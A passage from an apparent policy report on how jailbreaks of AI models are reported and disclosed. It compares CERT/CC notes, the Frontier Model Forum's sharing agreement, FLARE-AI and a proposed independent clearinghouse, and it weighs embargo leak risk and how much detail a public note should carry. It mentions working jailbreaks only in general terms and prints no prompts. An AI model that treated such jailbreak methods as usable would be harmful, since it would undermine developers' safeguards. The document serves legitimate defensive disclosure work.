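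FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its makers released it on 1 July 2026. The paper describes sending reports to dozens of organisations, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few had so far agreed to receive them. The makers do not appear to have published any usage figures since.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. FLARE-AI could save most of that time if enough recipients join. But Barton-Cooper's main difficulty was getting a company to respond. FLARE-AI delivers some reports to companies' official e-mail addresses, where they could still receive only automated replies.

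An easier form may also attract more weak reports. Some of the security researchers warned that people could flood the system with slightly different versions of the same prompt, and suggested using software to recognise reports with the same meaning. Otherwise, CERT/CC could face the same problem as the judges at DEF CON, but without the option of talking to participants in person.

### Sharing among competitors

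Companies can also warn one another without going through CERT/CC. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats from attackers, dangerous abilities in their models, and flaws such as jailbreaks. The Forum had already helped share lessons from Anthropic's publications about jailbreaks with researchers at other member companies, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

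Competitors need a formal agreement to share this information, partly because antitrust law limits what they may discuss and partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use another member's jailbreak to generate training data or to test its own model.

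This could be faster than a joint advisory, because the people who build the safeguards can exchange working examples directly. But in May 2026 the agreement covered only six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It did not cover DeepSeek, Mistral and X, three of the eight companies in CERT/CC's April note. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak still worked almost every time on DeepSeek's later model, so at least one company that needs the warning would not get it this way. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and is exploring ways to share with governments.

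The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at its members, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they shared or how many they fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much companies use the channel. It could publish this without describing any jailbreak or naming a company.

The Forum also argues that sharing a flaw with other companies should not trigger a legal duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That concern is reasonable, especially for minor flaws. But without such a duty, a government may never hear about a serious jailbreak that six companies have discussed, unless one of them decides to report it.

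A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced its own sharing rules in August 2026. Its more than 120 members are to report incidents, including near misses, in which AI agents break into other systems or reveal confidential information, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The rules mainly cover what agents do and wouldn't apply to most chatbot jailbreaks.

### The proposed independent clearinghouse

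Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that combines CERT/CC's independence with the Forum's exchange of technical material. It would handle flaws in AI models, unlike the US government's Gold Eagle, which handles flaws in ordinary software.

The clearinghouse would accept reports all year and have outside specialists check the dangerous answers. It would grade each jailbreak on a common severity scale, then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the flaw, and the clearinghouse could give them shared examples for training their classifiers. Afterwards, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

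These statistics may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because customers currently may not be able to tell a company that fixes jailbreaks in two days from one that takes six months. But time to fix is only meaningful if someone independent tests the fix, so the clearinghouse would need enough staff and access to retest each model.

Having developers fund the bounties creates a conflict of interest, because they would prefer low severity grades. Fixed contributions would help, since a company would gain nothing by having a particular report rejected. The clearinghouse would also hold dangerous answers and working jailbreaks from many companies, which would make it a tempting target. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to check the identity of everyone who submits a report. That makes sense for people handling weapon-related material, but it could deter finders who, like Pliny, prefer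 a pseudonym.

| | CERT/CC | Forum's agreement | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the flaw first | The companies CERT/CC contacts | Member companies | All affected developers and relevant governments |
| When the public learns | When CERT/CC publishes, 45 to 50 days after the first notice in the 2025 cases | Possibly never | After a limited embargo |
| Who can check the fix | CERT/CC, the finder and other users who know the method | Each company, and any member that tests another's model | The clearinghouse and the finder |

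Anyone who knows a jailbreak can test it on a public chatbot, so the last row mostly concerns who has the method and a reason to use it. The Forum does not describe a role for the outsider who found the flaw, and that person may not learn that other companies have received the report.

### Whether a shared embargo leaks

Each additional company that learns of a jailbreak during an embargo could leak it. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one company, 13% with seven (1 − 0.98^7) and 22% with twelve. No one appears to have published figures on leaks from AI embargoes, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

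A jailbreak can also become public because somebody else discovers it, however few companies know about it. If the chance of that is 20% over the same period, telling seven companies instead of one raises the total chance of exposure from 22% to 31%. In exchange for the added risk, six more companies get time to prepare, when they would otherwise remain vulnerable even if the jailbreak stayed secret.

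For most jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, it would be better to notify all the companies on the same day and keep the embargo short, since a company can often contain a jailbreak within days. The case for notifying everyone at once is weaker when one company's model is far more capable than the rest, because jailbreaking the weaker models may give an attacker little. A coordinator could then warn the most capable model's developer first.

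### Whether a public note helps attackers

CERT/CC's April note described both jailbreaks in general terms, and The Hacker News (2025) repeated the descriptions the following week. Neither of CERT/CC's notes included a ready-made prompt, but an experienced attacker could have worked out something similar. In the ChatGPT note, CERT/CC also mentioned conditions under which the attack worked better, information that did not help ordinary users.

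The harm was probably small in these cases. CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks in its April note low severity on their own, and attackers already had plenty of others. Some defenders may also have needed the descriptions, such as a small AI company that CERT/CC hadn't contacted, or a business that had built a product on one of the affected models.

The same amount of detail would be unwise for a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon. In that case, CERT/CC could publish the affected services, the severity and the status of the fixes, and send the method only to developers that ask for it and prove who they are. Barton-Cooper similarly offered affected developers a fuller version of his report.

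### Whether companies can ignore the coordinator

Companies can ignore CERT/CC's notices, since answering is voluntary. But a company that doesn't answer can still fix the flaw, and CERT/CC can publish without the company's consent, which is an advantage over a bounty with an NDA.

Publication puts little pressure on a company if the only consequence is a blank field, especially when readers can't tell whether the company never replied or replied by e-mail. CERT/CC could improve this without any new powers by trying the jailbreak on each service on the day of publication and reporting how often it worked. A company that had quietly fixed the flaw would get credit, and DeepSeek's "Not Affected" would have a test result beside it. Attackers could also see from the results which services were still vulnerable, so for a serious jailbreak, CERT/CC could give the slow companies a few more weeks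 before naming them.
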